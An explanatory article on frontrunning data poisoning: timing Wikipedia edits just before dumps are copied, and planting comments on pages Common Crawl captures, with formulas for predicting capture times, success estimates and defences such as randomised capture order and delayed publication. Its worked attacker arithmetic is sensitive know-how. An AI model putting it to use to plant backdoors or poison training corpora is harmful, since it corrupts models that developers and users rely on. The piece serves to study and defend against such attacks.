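# Frontrunning data poisoning: changing web content just before a training dataset copies it

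## How changing web pages become fixed training data

Data poisoning means putting chosen content into a machine-learning model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. The effect can be broad, such as a slanted account of some subject, or it can be a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase. In frontrunning poisoning, someone alters a web page shortly before it is copied into a dataset, so that the copy is made before anyone undoes the change. Even if the live page is corrected ten minutes later, the altered version stays in the dataset that people use for training.

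Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues described and named the attack in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), which the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a computer-security conference, published in 2024. They asked how an attacker could get bad data into a dataset. Most researchers in the already very large literature on poisoning had assumed that the attacker could modify the dataset, and studied what damage would follow or how to hide it. The name comes from finance, where front running means trading on private knowledge of a large order before that order moves the price. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, prohibits the practice in its rule *5270. Front Running of Block Transactions*. The dataset version does not require private knowledge, since dataset makers often publish their schedules.

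### From live page to training corpus

A language model is a program that learns to predict text. Developers train it mostly on stored files rather than the live web. A web page goes through several steps before it ends up in one of those files.

Someone has to copy a web page before it can become training data. For most of the web, a program called a crawler does this by requesting one address after another and storing whatever the servers send back. Some sites export their own databases instead, and Wikipedia calls its exports dumps. Both methods produce a snapshot, a fixed copy of a changing source, but a large source takes time to copy. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives billions of public web pages, needs about two weeks for a single crawl; its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) gives the crawl dates as 7 to 20 August. The English Wikipedia dumps that Carlini and colleagues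 studied in 2022 took nearly a day. Each page therefore has its own capture time, the moment when the crawler or export copies it, which is the moment that matters to an attacker.

The curator, meaning the person or body that makes a snapshot or dataset, then publishes it. Common Crawl releases a new archive each month, and the one for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages. Wikipedia's dumps are now monthly too. In 2022 they were scheduled for the 1st and the 20th, but in January 2026 Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the encyclopedia, decided to stop the mid-month updates (Wikimedia, 2026). Carlini and colleagues explain that people who want Wikipedia's text for training use the dumps because Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site.

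Raw crawls are full of menus, advertisements and repeated pages, which makes them poor training text. A curation pipeline turns them into a training corpus by extracting the text, detecting its language, filtering for quality and removing duplicates. Different groups run different pipelines over the same archive. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) identifies Common Crawl as the source of three widely used corpora, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline, so one bad capture can reach all three.

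It can also reach none of them. The purpose of the filters is to remove junk, not to catch attackers, but a filter that drops a page also drops whatever an attacker put on it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) adds a further obstacle: some pipelines have a model rewrite the crawled pages as synthetic text, and only some kinds of poison survive the rewriting. It helps to have a name for the overall odds. The inclusion probability is the chance that one attempted injection ends up in the final training corpus, and it is the product of two factors:

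inclusion probability = P(captured) × P(survives the pipeline, given capture)

If half of all attempts reach the snapshot and a fifth of those get through the pipeline, the inclusion probability is 10%. Estimates of the two factors come from different kinds of study, and it is easy to mistake one factor for the inclusion probability itself. For example, Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, but that figure covers only whether edits reach the snapshot.

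Much of the training of language models then starts from these few sources. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, cited by Common Crawl, found that at least 64% of 47 large language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's archive. According to Carlini and colleagues, Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an early Google language model. It made up 1.5% of the Pile, a later and much larger collection.

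### Datasets that ship only a list of links

Wikipedia's dumps and Common Crawl's archives contain the pages themselves, but many image datasets contain only web addresses, each with a caption or label, and leave every user to download the images. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion captioned images. In *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, a talk about the same research, Carlini (2023) said that "you don't" distribute a dataset with five billion images. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies of other people's pictures could also create privacy and copyright problems.

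When a dataset is published as a list of links, each user downloads the content separately, so two people who use the same list a year apart may get different pictures. In split-view poisoning, an attacker exploits this by changing what a listed web address returns after the dataset's maintainer has looked at it and before users download it. Carlini and colleagues studied one way to do this, buying domain names that their owners have let expire. The attacker then controls the address for as long as the registration lasts, and so does not need to know when anyone will download the content.

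This attack has a remedy. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. Suppose the maintainer records a hash of every image on first collecting it, and users throw away any download whose hash is different. A substituted picture then never reaches a model. (Many harmless changes, such as resizing, also alter the hash, so users lose good images too.)

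The same hash does not protect against frontrunning, because the curator would compute it from a copy that already contains the harmful text. Every user who checked the poisoned file against the hash would find that it matched.

The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2024 conference seem to have overlooked this difference. They complained that the attack works "only in situations where standard integrity protection measures are absent". Carlini and colleagues replied that every large-scale dataset of the past decade lacks these measures, and that research on defences that hardly anyone uses is still worth doing. That is a reasonable answer for lists of links, but a stronger answer for frontrunning is that an integrity check would not have stopped it.

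### An edit that lasts ten minutes

Suppose someone puts a false sentence into an encyclopedia article at 14:00, and the export copies the article at 14:05. At 14:10 a volunteer notices the sentence and reverts, or undoes, the edit. Readers then see the corrected article, but a developer who downloads the export a week later still gets the false sentence.

The time between a harmful change and its removal from the live page is the moderation delay, written Δ. Here it is ten minutes. If t is the capture time and e is the time of the edit, the edit gets into the snapshot when

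t − Δ ≤ e ≤ t

which in the example means any time from 13:55 to 14:05. An edit at 13:50 would be gone by 14:00, and an edit at 14:06 would come too late. Someone who edits at random moments has poor odds: with one dump in a 30-day month, the window is ten minutes out of 43,200, or about 1 chance in 4,300. This is why ordinary vandalism seldom matters much for training data, and why knowing the capture time matters so much. An attacker who knows it can simply choose the right ten minutes.

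Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker with little skill or money who can alter a small number of pages. The attacker knows only what the curator publishes about the dataset, and cannot add pages to the dataset or remove them. They also assume that everyone who makes or distributes the dataset is honest. They leave out break-ins to web servers and interference with network traffic, reasoning that these would only make poisoning easier.

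### Four conditions, and the defences against each

Carlini and colleagues attribute frontrunning to predictable snapshot schedules, slow moderation and the fact that snapshots do not change once they are out. The attacker must also be able to write to the page in the first place. That gives four conditions:

1. Write access. The attacker can put text on the source. Almost anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, and many websites accept comments from strangers.
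2. Foresight. The attacker can predict the capture time closely enough to act just before it.
3. Survival. Nobody removes the change before the capture time.
4. Permanence. Nobody corrects the copy afterwards.

The longer an attacker's text stays on a page, the less precisely the attacker needs to predict when the crawler will copy the page. If moderators take a week to react, it is enough to know the capture time to within a week. On a neglected blog where nobody ever deletes comments, the attacker can post on any day and wait for the crawler. Strictly speaking, that is no longer frontrunning, though the text enters the corpus the same way.

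Archived web pages stay fixed partly because of policy. Common Crawl describes its raw archive files as "append-only and immutable once written". In *Setting the Record Straight*, its executive director, Skrenta (2025), wrote that the organisation cannot edit these files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for its articles to be removed, Common Crawl filters their addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public search tools. The dispute Skrenta addressed was about copyright and paywalls, not poisoning, but the same technical limit applies. A correction therefore appears only in later archives.

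Each defence breaks one or more of the conditions. Shuffling the order in which a curator copies pages removes foresight. The attacker may still know the day of the dump but not the minute a page will be copied, and so has to keep the harmful text in place for much longer. Delaying publication targets permanence, because the curator holds the copy for longer than Δ and applies any reverts that trusted moderators make in that time. In the example above, a half-hour delay would have been enough to include the 14:10 revert in the dump. Faster moderation makes survival less likely, and restrictions on who may edit a page reduce write access.

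Provenance, a record of where content came from, who changed it and when, works less directly. A curator with this record can give less weight to text from an hour-old account, which narrows write access in practice. The record also lets curators find and drop a bad passage later, if somebody is willing to issue a corrected corpus. Hashes, as explained above, break none of the four conditions. They stop split-view poisoning because they protect a file after it is published.

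Most of these defences work only if somebody recognises the harmful text. Carlini and colleagues concede that an attacker might make changes that look valid to a human reviewer and affect only a model. Delaying a dump by a day doesn't help if nobody reverts the edit in that time. Δ also varies from page to page, so a delay long enough for a busy article may be too short for an obscure one.

### Why a static file is easier to defend

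CIFAR-10, a small 2009 collection of labelled photographs, is a single file that is not supposed to change. An attacker would ordinarily poison such a file by tampering with the stored copy, for instance by breaking into the server that hosts it. But other people hold older copies and can detect the change by comparing hashes. Anyone with a good copy can then restore the original.

Frontrunning leaves the defender without that comparison. The attack came before the June dump existed, so there is no clean version of that dump. A difference from the May dump doesn't prove an attack, because articles also change for legitimate reasons. Wikipedia does keep a public edit history, where a curator who looked could find the 14:00 edit and the revert ten minutes later. According to Carlini and colleagues, Common Crawl has no trusted reference copy and no curator able to spot malicious edits. There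 is also no realistic limit on how much a page may change between two visits.

Checking the source is also misleading. Someone who finds an odd sentence in a corpus and opens the page it came from will see a clean page, and will probably assume that an editor has since corrected an old mistake. The page would look the same after routine vandalism repair, so its current state is very little evidence of whether anyone timed the original edit to get into the corpus.

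One good hash is enough to verify a fixed dataset like CIFAR-10, but Wikipedia and Common Crawl make new copies every month. An attacker who mistimes an edit in March can try again in April, and moderators have to catch bad edits in time for each copy. A clean April snapshot does not repair a poisoned March one. Google made C4 in 2019 from a single Common Crawl snapshot, so a developer who trains on C4 today still gets the pages as they were when crawled.

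## Wikipedia's dumps: editing an article just before it is copied

Carlini and colleagues worked out the odds of frontrunning in most detail for Wikipedia. Their figures come from 2022, when the dumps were still made twice a month, so they don't give the odds an attacker faces now.

An attacker in 2022 had to estimate when the export would copy a particular article and how long a bad edit to it would last. Carlini and colleagues measured both from published dumps and public edit records. They wrote that planting bad edits and timing the response would have been more accurate, but they never edited Wikipedia because they thought doing so would be unethical and did not want to harm the community of volunteer editors.

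### Why the capture times were predictable

Since a dump took nearly a day, knowing its date was not enough to time an edit. Several programs, called workers, copied articles at the same time. The export software sorted the articles by their numerical IDs and split them into consecutive chunks, one per worker. Each worker then copied its articles in order, from the lowest ID to the highest.

Suppose ten workers split 1,000 articles between them. They would copy articles 1, 101 and 201 at almost the same moment at the start, and articles 100, 200 and 300 together at the end. A graph of capture time against article ID would look like the teeth of a saw. Carlini and colleagues drew such a graph for the dump of 1 June 2022, with a point for each edit, coloured by whether the dump included it. Within each chunk, an almost straight line separated the edits that got in from those that missed. An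 edit could therefore miss the dump even though a later edit to another article got in.

Wikimedia also published live statistics on dumps in progress, so anyone could see when one had started. And the workers kept nearly the same pace from one dump to the next. If a worker reached an article six hours into the last dump, it would reach the same article about six hours into the next one:

predicted capture time = start of this dump + (previous capture time − start of previous dump)

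With t₀ for the start of a dump and t̂ for the predicted capture time, this is

t̂ = t₀ + (t_prev − t₀,prev)

For example, if the previous dump started at 02:00 and a worker copied the article at 08:00, the predicted copy time for a new dump that starts at 03:00 is 09:00.

### Recovering past capture times from edit histories

The formula needs each article's previous capture time, which the dumps did not list. Wikipedia does record the time of every edit, so the capture must have happened after the last edit that appears in the dump and before the first edit that does not. For a rarely edited article, those two edits are often several days apart, which is far too wide a range to be useful.

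Neighbouring articles narrow the gap because each worker copied articles in increasing order of ID. Here is an invented example with three articles from the same chunk.

| Article ID | Last edit in the dump | First edit missing from the dump |
|---|---|---|
| 501 | 1 June, 09:10 | 3 June, 16:00 |
| 502 | 27 May, 11:00 | 2 June, 20:00 |
| 503 | 30 May, 08:00 | 1 June, 09:40 |

The worker copied article 502 between 09:10 and 09:40 on 1 June. It had already copied article 501, and we know it did so no earlier than 09:10 because the dump contains that article's 09:10 edit. It copied article 503 after article 502, and we know it did so before 09:40 because that article's 09:40 edit is missing. From article 502's history alone, we could only place the copy within a span of more than six days.

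Carlini and colleagues did this for whole chunks at a time. They then used the workers' steady pace again, fitting a straight line through each worker's intervals to estimate when each article was captured. The true times are unknown, so they calculated the largest possible error for each estimate, which is the distance to the farther end of its interval. These maximum errors averaged 27 minutes, and the real errors were probably smaller.

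To test the forecasts, they predicted the capture times for a later dump and compared them with the times they recovered from that dump by the same method. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes. But the recovered times were also estimates, so they added the two errors and concluded that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour of the copy, on average. That is accurate enough to be worrying, but much less precise than the paper's earlier claim that an attacker could predict the time "down to the minute".

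The errors also leaned one way. Dumps tended to speed up slightly over time, so workers usually reached an article somewhat before the predicted moment, and an attacker who trusted the prediction exactly would often have been too late. (The caption under the paper's graph of these errors gives the opposite direction. The explanation in the text, that dumps sped up, only fits predictions that were too late.)

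### How long bad edits lasted

How much a one-hour error matters depends on the moderation delay. To measure this delay, Carlini and colleagues collected every edit made to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. Editors who undo a change often leave a comment with standard wording, and many of their tools insert one automatically. The researchers read a sample of comments, listed phrases typical of reverts, and counted any edit whose comment contained one of them as a revert. They assumed that each revert undid the edit immediately before it, and took the time between the two as the moderation delay.

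| Time since the edit | Share of reverts that took longer |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | about 50% |
| 30 minutes | about 35% |
| 1 hour | about 32% |
| 1 day | about 10% |

Half of these edits disappeared almost immediately, but those that lasted half an hour tended to last much longer. The share still in place fell by only three percentage points between 30 minutes and an hour. This matters more to an attacker than the typical delay before removal, because an edit made an hour before the copy had nearly the same chance of lasting until then as one made half an hour before.

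The paper also gives an average delay of 2.5 hours, which seems inconsistent with the table. If 10% of reverts took more than a day, they would add at least 2.4 hours to the average, and the 22% that took between an hour and a day would add at least another 0.2, for a total of at least 2.6 hours. Perhaps the average leaves out the slowest reverts, or one of the figures is rounded coarsely.

The method has several biases, most of which make moderators look faster than they were. Carlini and colleagues point out that the measured delay is too short if the vandalism was two or three edits back. Searching for standard phrases also picks up many automated reverts, which are presumably quicker than manual ones. Edits that were never reverted, the best outcome for an attacker, are missing from the data.

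On the other hand, the table may overstate how long editors took to revert plain vandalism. A search for revert comments also finds reverts over honest disagreements, and editors can take longer to dispute a paragraph's wording than to notice an obscenity.

### From timing and delay to 6.5%

Editing earlier makes an attacker less likely to miss the copy, but gives moderators more time to revert the edit first. To find the best compromise, Carlini and colleagues imagined an attacker who shifts every edit by the same offset, a, from its predicted capture time. A negative offset means editing earlier than the prediction. They then calculated

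success share = average, over all articles, of (1 if the edit is in time, otherwise 0) × (chance that nobody reverts it before the copy)

In symbols, with N articles, and with lowᵢ and highᵢ for the earliest and latest times at which a worker could have copied article i:

A(a) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[t̂ᵢ + a ≤ lowᵢ] × (1 − p_rev(t̂ᵢ + a, highᵢ))

1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. p_rev is the probability that someone reverts the edit between the two given times. The calculation deliberately assumes the worst timing for the attacker. An edit must come before the earliest possible copy and last until the latest possible one.

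Three invented articles show how the offset works. The example uses the survival rates from the table above, 35% after 30 minutes and 32% after an hour, and assumes that 30% of edits survive for 90 minutes.

| Article | Predicted copy | Possible copy times | Chance if edited 30 minutes early | Chance if edited 60 minutes early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12:00 | 11:45 to 12:00 | 35% (must last 30 minutes) | 32% (must last 60 minutes) |
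| B | 15:00 | 14:50 to 15:30 | 32% (must last 60 minutes) | 30% (must last 90 minutes) |
| C | 18:00 | 17:15 to 18:00 | 0% (edit at 17:30 may be too late) | 32% (must last 60 minutes) |
| Average | | | 22% | 31% |

Editing an hour early slightly lowers the attacker's estimated chance of success on articles A and B but raises it from zero on article C. That zero is an example of the harshness, because an edit at 17:30 had a decent chance if the worker in fact reached article C at 17:50. Editing much earlier would eventually reduce the attacker's success, since every edit would be in time but few would last until the article was copied.

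Carlini and colleagues computed this average for English Wikipedia at a range of offsets. The highest value was 0.065, which is where the 6.5% comes from.

The 6.5% figure is surprisingly low given the researchers' other results. If an attacker edited every article a full day before its predicted copy, hardly any edits would be late, since most predictions were accurate to within about an hour. About 10% of reverts took more than a day, so about 10% of the edits should still have been there when the articles were copied. The best offset should do at least as well. Rounding might explain the difference, or the researchers may have tried only offsets close to zero. In either case, 6.5% looks more like a lower bound than a central estimate, and they call their own analysis conservative.

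### How to read the 6.5%

Carlini and colleagues calculate that an attacker could "poison 6.5% of Wikipedia documents". To reach that share, the attacker would have had to try to edit every article. English Wikipedia had about six and a half million articles in mid-2022, so attempting them all in a day would have required about 75 edits per second. The calculation leaves out Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its bans on vandals' IP addresses, which they say would probably have prevented anyone from reaching 6.5%.

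The number is better read as the odds that a single attempt succeeds, roughly 1 in 15. Someone who maliciously edited 100 articles would expect six or seven poisoned versions to end up in the dump. Rate limits are a much smaller obstacle at that scale, though a burst of vandalism from one account would still attract attention.

Wikipedia produced a dump about every 15 days in 2022. If the average delay really was 2.5 hours, an edit made at a random moment had about a 0.7% chance of being live when a worker copied the page. Timing the edit therefore improved the odds about ninefold, and the figures used here probably understate a timed edit's chance of being copied.

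The choice of offset is another weak point. Carlini and colleagues picked the value of a that turned out best, which an attacker couldn't have known beforehand, and they admit that this is a way to "cheat". They don't think it matters much, because an attacker with records of many earlier dumps could have estimated a good offset. That seems right for edits made too early, since the chance of surviving fell slowly after the first half hour. An offset that made edits slightly too late would have reduced the attack's success more.

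They also allowed only one attempt per article, which makes the estimate too low for a determined attacker. An attacker could restore the text after each revert, keeping it live for more of the time around the copy, or try again at the next dump. If each attempt had an independent 6.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would be 1 − 0.935¹⁰, or about 49%. Real attempts would not be independent, however. Editors who have reverted the same sentence three times can block the account or restrict editing of the page, and an article whose capture time was hard to predict in one dump may well be hard to predict in the next.

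The biggest unknown is how noticeable the attacker's edit would be. The 6.5% figure is based on how long people took to revert edits in 2021 and 2022, so it applies to an edit about as noticeable as those. A string of nonsense meant to act as a trigger would probably be reverted sooner. A small, plausible change to a date might remain through several dumps.

Carlini and colleagues argue that 6.5%, though it applies only to the dump, is orders of magnitude more than earlier poisoning attacks needed. That comparison depends on training experiments, not on facts about Wikipedia.

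### Other languages

Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for 35 other languages from Wiki-40B, a collection of Wikipedia text in 40 languages that developers often use to train multilingual models. They made a new list of revert phrases for each language. They left out German, Chinese and Czech because they could not get the dumps for the right dates, and Tagalog because it had too little data.

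Of the 35, 22 were easier targets than English. The success share ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

According to the paper, smaller editions were easier to poison because their dumps were more predictable, rather than because they had fewer moderators. A small edition takes less time to copy, so the capture times of its pages can drift less. It also changes less between dumps, which keeps the pace of copying steadier. Some of the bigger editions, such as Spanish and Italian, had results close to those for English.

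The method is poor at showing the effect of thin moderation, because it needs many edits to recover past capture times and quiet editions have few. Their intervals are wide, and a wide interval lowers the result because the formula assumes the worst case for the attacker at both ends. Carlini and colleagues give this as the reason for the very low results for the Slovak and Slovenian editions. A low figure could therefore mean that an edition was well defended, or only that too few people edited it for the method to work.

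Evidence on moderation in smaller communities is patchy. *Online Disinformation and the Role of Wikipedia* (Saez-Trumper, 2019), a literature review from the Wikimedia Foundation, found that under-resourced topics and communities are especially vulnerable to disinformation. According to the review, Wikipedia's main defence is its volunteers, especially the patrollers who check for bad edits. A coordinated group's success against them depends on its size relative to the community. The volunteers of Bulgarian Wikinews, a news site in the same family as Wikipedia, had voted to close it because they lacked the time to fight propaganda there.

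*Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon* (Baker and Al Sawadi, 2026) compared 80 English articles with 20 Arabic ones from January 2021 to March 2025. The Arabic articles had less editing, less debate on their talk pages and lower revert rates. These differences are consistent with thinner moderation but don't establish it, because 20 articles is a small sample and a low revert rate could simply mean that there were fewer bad edits to revert. Frontrunning also depends on how quickly bad edits are reverted rather than on the number of reverts.

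The Greenlandic Wikipedia is a more extreme case. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (Pam, 2025) excerpts a September 2025 MIT Technology Review article about it. When Kenneth Wehr took over managing the edition about four years earlier, he began by deleting almost everything, because he thought it could not survive otherwise. Nobody has suggested that the deleted pages were an attack. But if most of an edition can be bad enough to delete and still stay online until one person arrives to delete it, an attacker there does not need to know when the dump runs. Greenlandic is not among the languages of Wiki-40B, so the calculations for 2022 leave out editions of this kind.

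Bad text in a small edition can also affect a model more. Carlini and colleagues note that multilingual datasets generally depend on Wikipedia more than English ones do. Google, for example, trained the multilingual version of BERT entirely on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. The editions that were easier to poison therefore often made up a larger share of a model's training text in their language.

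### Databases built from dumps

People use Wikipedia dumps to build databases as well as language models. In an appendix to the first version of their paper, Carlini and colleagues discuss databases such as DBpedia, a public project whose software extracts facts from Wikipedia and stores them in a searchable form. Much of the material comes from infoboxes, the panels at the side of many articles that give details such as a person's birth date and occupation.

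People can ask such a database questions that no single article answers, such as the appendix's example, "which politicians were gang members?" The database returns every entry that meets both conditions. An attacker who got one false detail about a politician into the dump could add that person to the list.

This is much easier than changing a language model. One false sentence among the many documents a model learns from may have no visible effect, but a database returns whatever is in the entry, so one edit is enough to make one answer wrong. Carlini and colleagues suggest that an attacker might use this to harm a particular person, or might spread false entries through the database to make totals and averages less reliable.

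Carlini and colleagues also expect that a poisoned entry could remain in use for several months, because dumps are infrequent and the people who run these databases may update them even less often. But a wrong entry is easier to correct than a trained model. Someone who doubts the entry can check the Wikipedia article and its edit history, and the maintainers can fix it without rebuilding the rest of the database.

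Poisoned dumps can also affect some training and test sets for question answering. LC-QuAD pairs each question in ordinary English with a formal database query, and the correct answer is whatever the database returns. A poisoned entry therefore changes the answer even if nobody alters the dataset. Other datasets store the answers themselves, so a later poisoned dump can't change them if the original dump was clean. But if a developer uses clean questions and answers to further train a model that was first trained on a poisoned dump, the poisoned text is still part of that model's training.

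### Has anyone done it?

As of December 2026, no one has publicly documented a case of someone timing an edit to get it into a Wikipedia dump. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset by any method. The search for past attacks they describe covered image datasets with expired domains and found no evidence of poisoning. They told researchers at Wikimedia about the weakness in its dumps before publishing, and Wikimedia acknowledged it.

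Later writers have sometimes described the estimate as if the poisoning had actually happened. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists Carlini and colleagues' work on Wikipedia among "Prominent Real-World Data Poisoning Case Studies". It cites evidence that attackers can poison "6%–7% of Wikipedia tokens" (the short pieces of text that language models process) by timing their edits, with measurable contamination of major training corpora as the result. The original figure was a share of articles, not of text, and a successful edit might change one sentence in a long article. Carlini and colleagues also measured no contamination, since they had made no edits that could cause any.

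The real activity that Hershkovitz describes is systematic pro-Kremlin editing of Wikipedia. It deserves attention because it could affect training data, but it is not evidence of frontrunning. People who edit for propaganda want readers to see the result, so they try to write text that will stay in the article, and they don't need to time such edits to just before a dump.

No case is known, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a single timed edit looks like ordinary vandalism. A large campaign would be easier to find in the public edit histories. The timing of ordinary vandalism should be unrelated to when articles are copied, so an unusual number of short-lived edits in the hour or so before copying would be suspicious. An attack on only a handful of articles would not produce this pattern.

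## Common Crawl: comments posted on other people's websites

Common Crawl's visits are much harder to predict than Wikipedia's dumps were in 2022. Its crawler visited 40.2 million web hosts in August 2026, according to Common Crawl, and it doesn't visit the same pages every month or at a fixed hour. But most websites have nobody checking new text as Wikipedia's patrollers do, so an attacker can often leave text in place until the crawler arrives.

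### How the crawler picks its pages

The monthly crawls vary in start date and length. In 2026 the April crawl began on the 10th and the June crawl on the 2nd, according to Common Crawl's *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) and *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). The July crawl took 19 days, while those of April and August took 14. An outsider can therefore guess the right fortnight fairly well, but would have trouble guessing the start day.

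It is also uncertain which pages the crawler will visit. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the dataset as a sample of the web that generally includes only a randomly selected part of any site. When Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, asked how the organisation chooses, its engineer Sebastian Nagel described a database of known addresses and the steps that turn it into a list of pages to fetch:

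1. The software gives each page a score, which starts from how well other pages link to it. The score rises a little for every day since the crawler last visited the page, and more if the crawler has never seen it. It falls for every day since the crawler last found the address, and it falls again if the last visit returned an error or an unchanged page.
2. The software drops pages whose score is below a threshold.
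3. It takes the highest-scoring pages from each site, up to a limit for that site.
4. It divides them among 100 batches, which the crawler fetches one after another.

Nagel called the choice of pages from the database "strictly speaking deterministic", but chance affects which addresses get into the database. Answering Kim (2023), in *Question about the process of crawling*, Nagel added that a random factor influences when the crawler returns to a page. About 60% of captures were return visits at that time. The share now seems somewhat higher, at about two thirds, since 0.7 billion of the 2.14 billion pages in the August 2026 crawl were new to Common Crawl.

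The database is private, Nagel told Stegrell (2023) in *Mixture of questions*, but most of its information also appears in a public index, where anyone can look up whether a past crawl captured a particular page. A few pages with very high scores appear in almost every crawl, but even for those pages the hour of the next visit is hard to predict. A 14-day crawl has 100 batches, each lasting about three hours and twenty minutes if they all take equally long. A small site goes into a more or less randomly selected batch, so the hour of last month's visit is little help in predicting the hour of this month's.

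### Leaving text up instead of timing it

Suppose the crawler will visit a page once during a 14-day crawl, and any moment is equally likely. Someone posts a comment during the crawl, and the site's owner deletes it after a delay Δ. If the whole period falls within the crawl, which has length L, the chance that the crawler copies the comment is

P(captured) = Δ / L

A comment that lasts ten minutes has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being copied by Common Crawl. The chance rises to 7% for a comment that lasts a day and 50% for one that lasts a week. A one-day comment is about as likely to be copied as a timed edit to English Wikipedia (6.5%), and the attacker doesn't have to predict the hour of the copy.

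Carlini and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the attacker buys an expired domain that earlier crawls included, so there are no moderators to remove the planted content. They did not plant anything this way, but they owned several expired domains for another part of their research, and one of these received more than 90% of the traffic they recorded. Controlling a page evidently doesn't guarantee many visits, though these domains returned errors for every page except the home page, which may have reduced visits from crawlers.

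Comment sections fall somewhere between Wikipedia and a site the attacker owns. Many sites have spam filters, and some have people who read every comment before it appears. They lack Wikipedia's large body of volunteers and its public record of reverts. A deleted comment usually leaves no public trace, so nobody can calculate Δ for the web as a whole the way Carlini and colleagues did for Wikipedia.

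The sites with the weakest moderation are probably not the ones the crawler visits most. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data for AI Ranking Signals* (Common Crawl, 2026) explains that the crawler visits sites more often if they are close to the centre of the web's network of links. In *Measuring Crawled Coverage of a Website in Common Crawl* (Common Crawl, 2026), the organisation's chief technology officer says that the crawler returns less and less often to pages that seldom change. A comment on an abandoned blog might stay up for years, but the crawler might take a long time to return. An attacker can make up for this uncertainty by posting on many pages.

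### Following a comment into a training corpus

Getting into a crawl is only the first factor in the inclusion probability. Victoria Graf and colleagues, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, published in July 2026, tried to estimate the whole of it for comments. They call their method HalfLife. It multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts the text) × P(text is extracted, given that) × P(page survives curation, given both)

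The researchers searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive for signs of comment software. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages.

The researchers edited stored copies of web pages rather than posting on real websites, which could have harmed the sites and their users. They chose pages that already had comments and replaced some of those comments with their own question-and-answer text, which averaged 37.5 words. They also posted comments on private test copies of WordPress, the most common blogging software, to check that a crawler would find the comments in the page's code. When they ran a standard text-extraction program on the altered pages, 71.9% of the planted comments were still in the output.

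The last step was curation. Graf and colleagues used the filters from Dolma 3, an openly published training corpus.

| Filter | Share of pages it keeps |
|---|---|
| Simple rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| English only | 40.4% |
| Quality score | 47.1% |
| All three | 5.5% |

The shares multiply to 5.5% because each filter sees only the pages that the previous one kept. A further filter for duplicate documents removed none of the planted text. The result for all the stages is

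0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference.) An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus, the number that other researchers found enough to plant a backdoor, would have to try 250 / 0.0013 pages, or roughly 190,000.

Many of these attempts take little work, because an attempt ends at once if the page has no comment section. Only 3.4% of the 190,000 pages, about 6,500, would receive a comment. Each posted comment has an estimated chance of 0.719 × 0.055, or about 1 in 25, of ending up in the corpus.

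The filters did little to single out the planted text. Curation kept 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of the altered pages, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The filters evaluate whole documents, so a few dozen words under a long article hardly affect the result. This probably also explains why the researchers gained almost nothing by having a language model reword the comments over several rounds.

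The English filter is not really an obstacle to poisoning either, because it removes pages in other languages whether or not anyone has tampered with them. Burns (2026), in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*, reports that roughly 41% of a recent crawl was in English, almost the same as the share of pages that pass the filter.

### What the estimate leaves out

HalfLife starts from pages that Common Crawl has already captured. A real attacker would post a comment after that capture and need the crawler to return while the comment was still up. The estimate includes neither the return visit nor the moderation delay. If the crawler returned to half of the pages in time, for example, the inclusion probability would halve and the attacker would have to try 380,000 pages.

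The 3.4% figure is also uncertain. Graf and colleagues looked for comments in stored pages and acknowledge that some sites may have protections against automated posting that aren't visible in a stored page. An appendix reports 372,883 pages with comment software, only 84,429 of which had forms that let people post without an account. If the same proportion of pages in the 3.4% require accounts, an attacker without accounts would have to try about 820,000 pages.

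But the two counts are hard to reconcile. The appendix covers 100 of the archive's 100,000 files, and the whole archive holds 2.16 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025). On average, 100 files would contain about 2.16 million pages, so 372,883 pages would be 17% of them, not 3.4%. The appendix may count every page that runs comment software, including those where nobody has commented. By the same arithmetic, pages with open forms make up 3.9% of the total, so 3.4% could be a reasonable figure for pages where anyone can post, even though the researchers calculated it differently.

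They tested only one curation pipeline. Companies that keep their filters secret may remove more or fewer of these pages. Some companies also run their own crawlers, which may visit different sites on different schedules. The 0.13% is best read as a rough estimate for an open English-language corpus, assuming the comments stay up and the crawler returns.

### The comparison with Wikipedia

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than all of Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. This doesn't show that comments are a bigger threat than edits to Wikipedia, because 0.13% is the chance that one attempt succeeds. To poison that share of the crawl, an attacker would have to try every page in it. For the December 2025 archive, that would mean visiting 2.16 billion pages and leaving comments on about 73 million of them. Someone who tried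 190,000 pages, fewer than one in 10,000, would end up with 250 poisoned documents.

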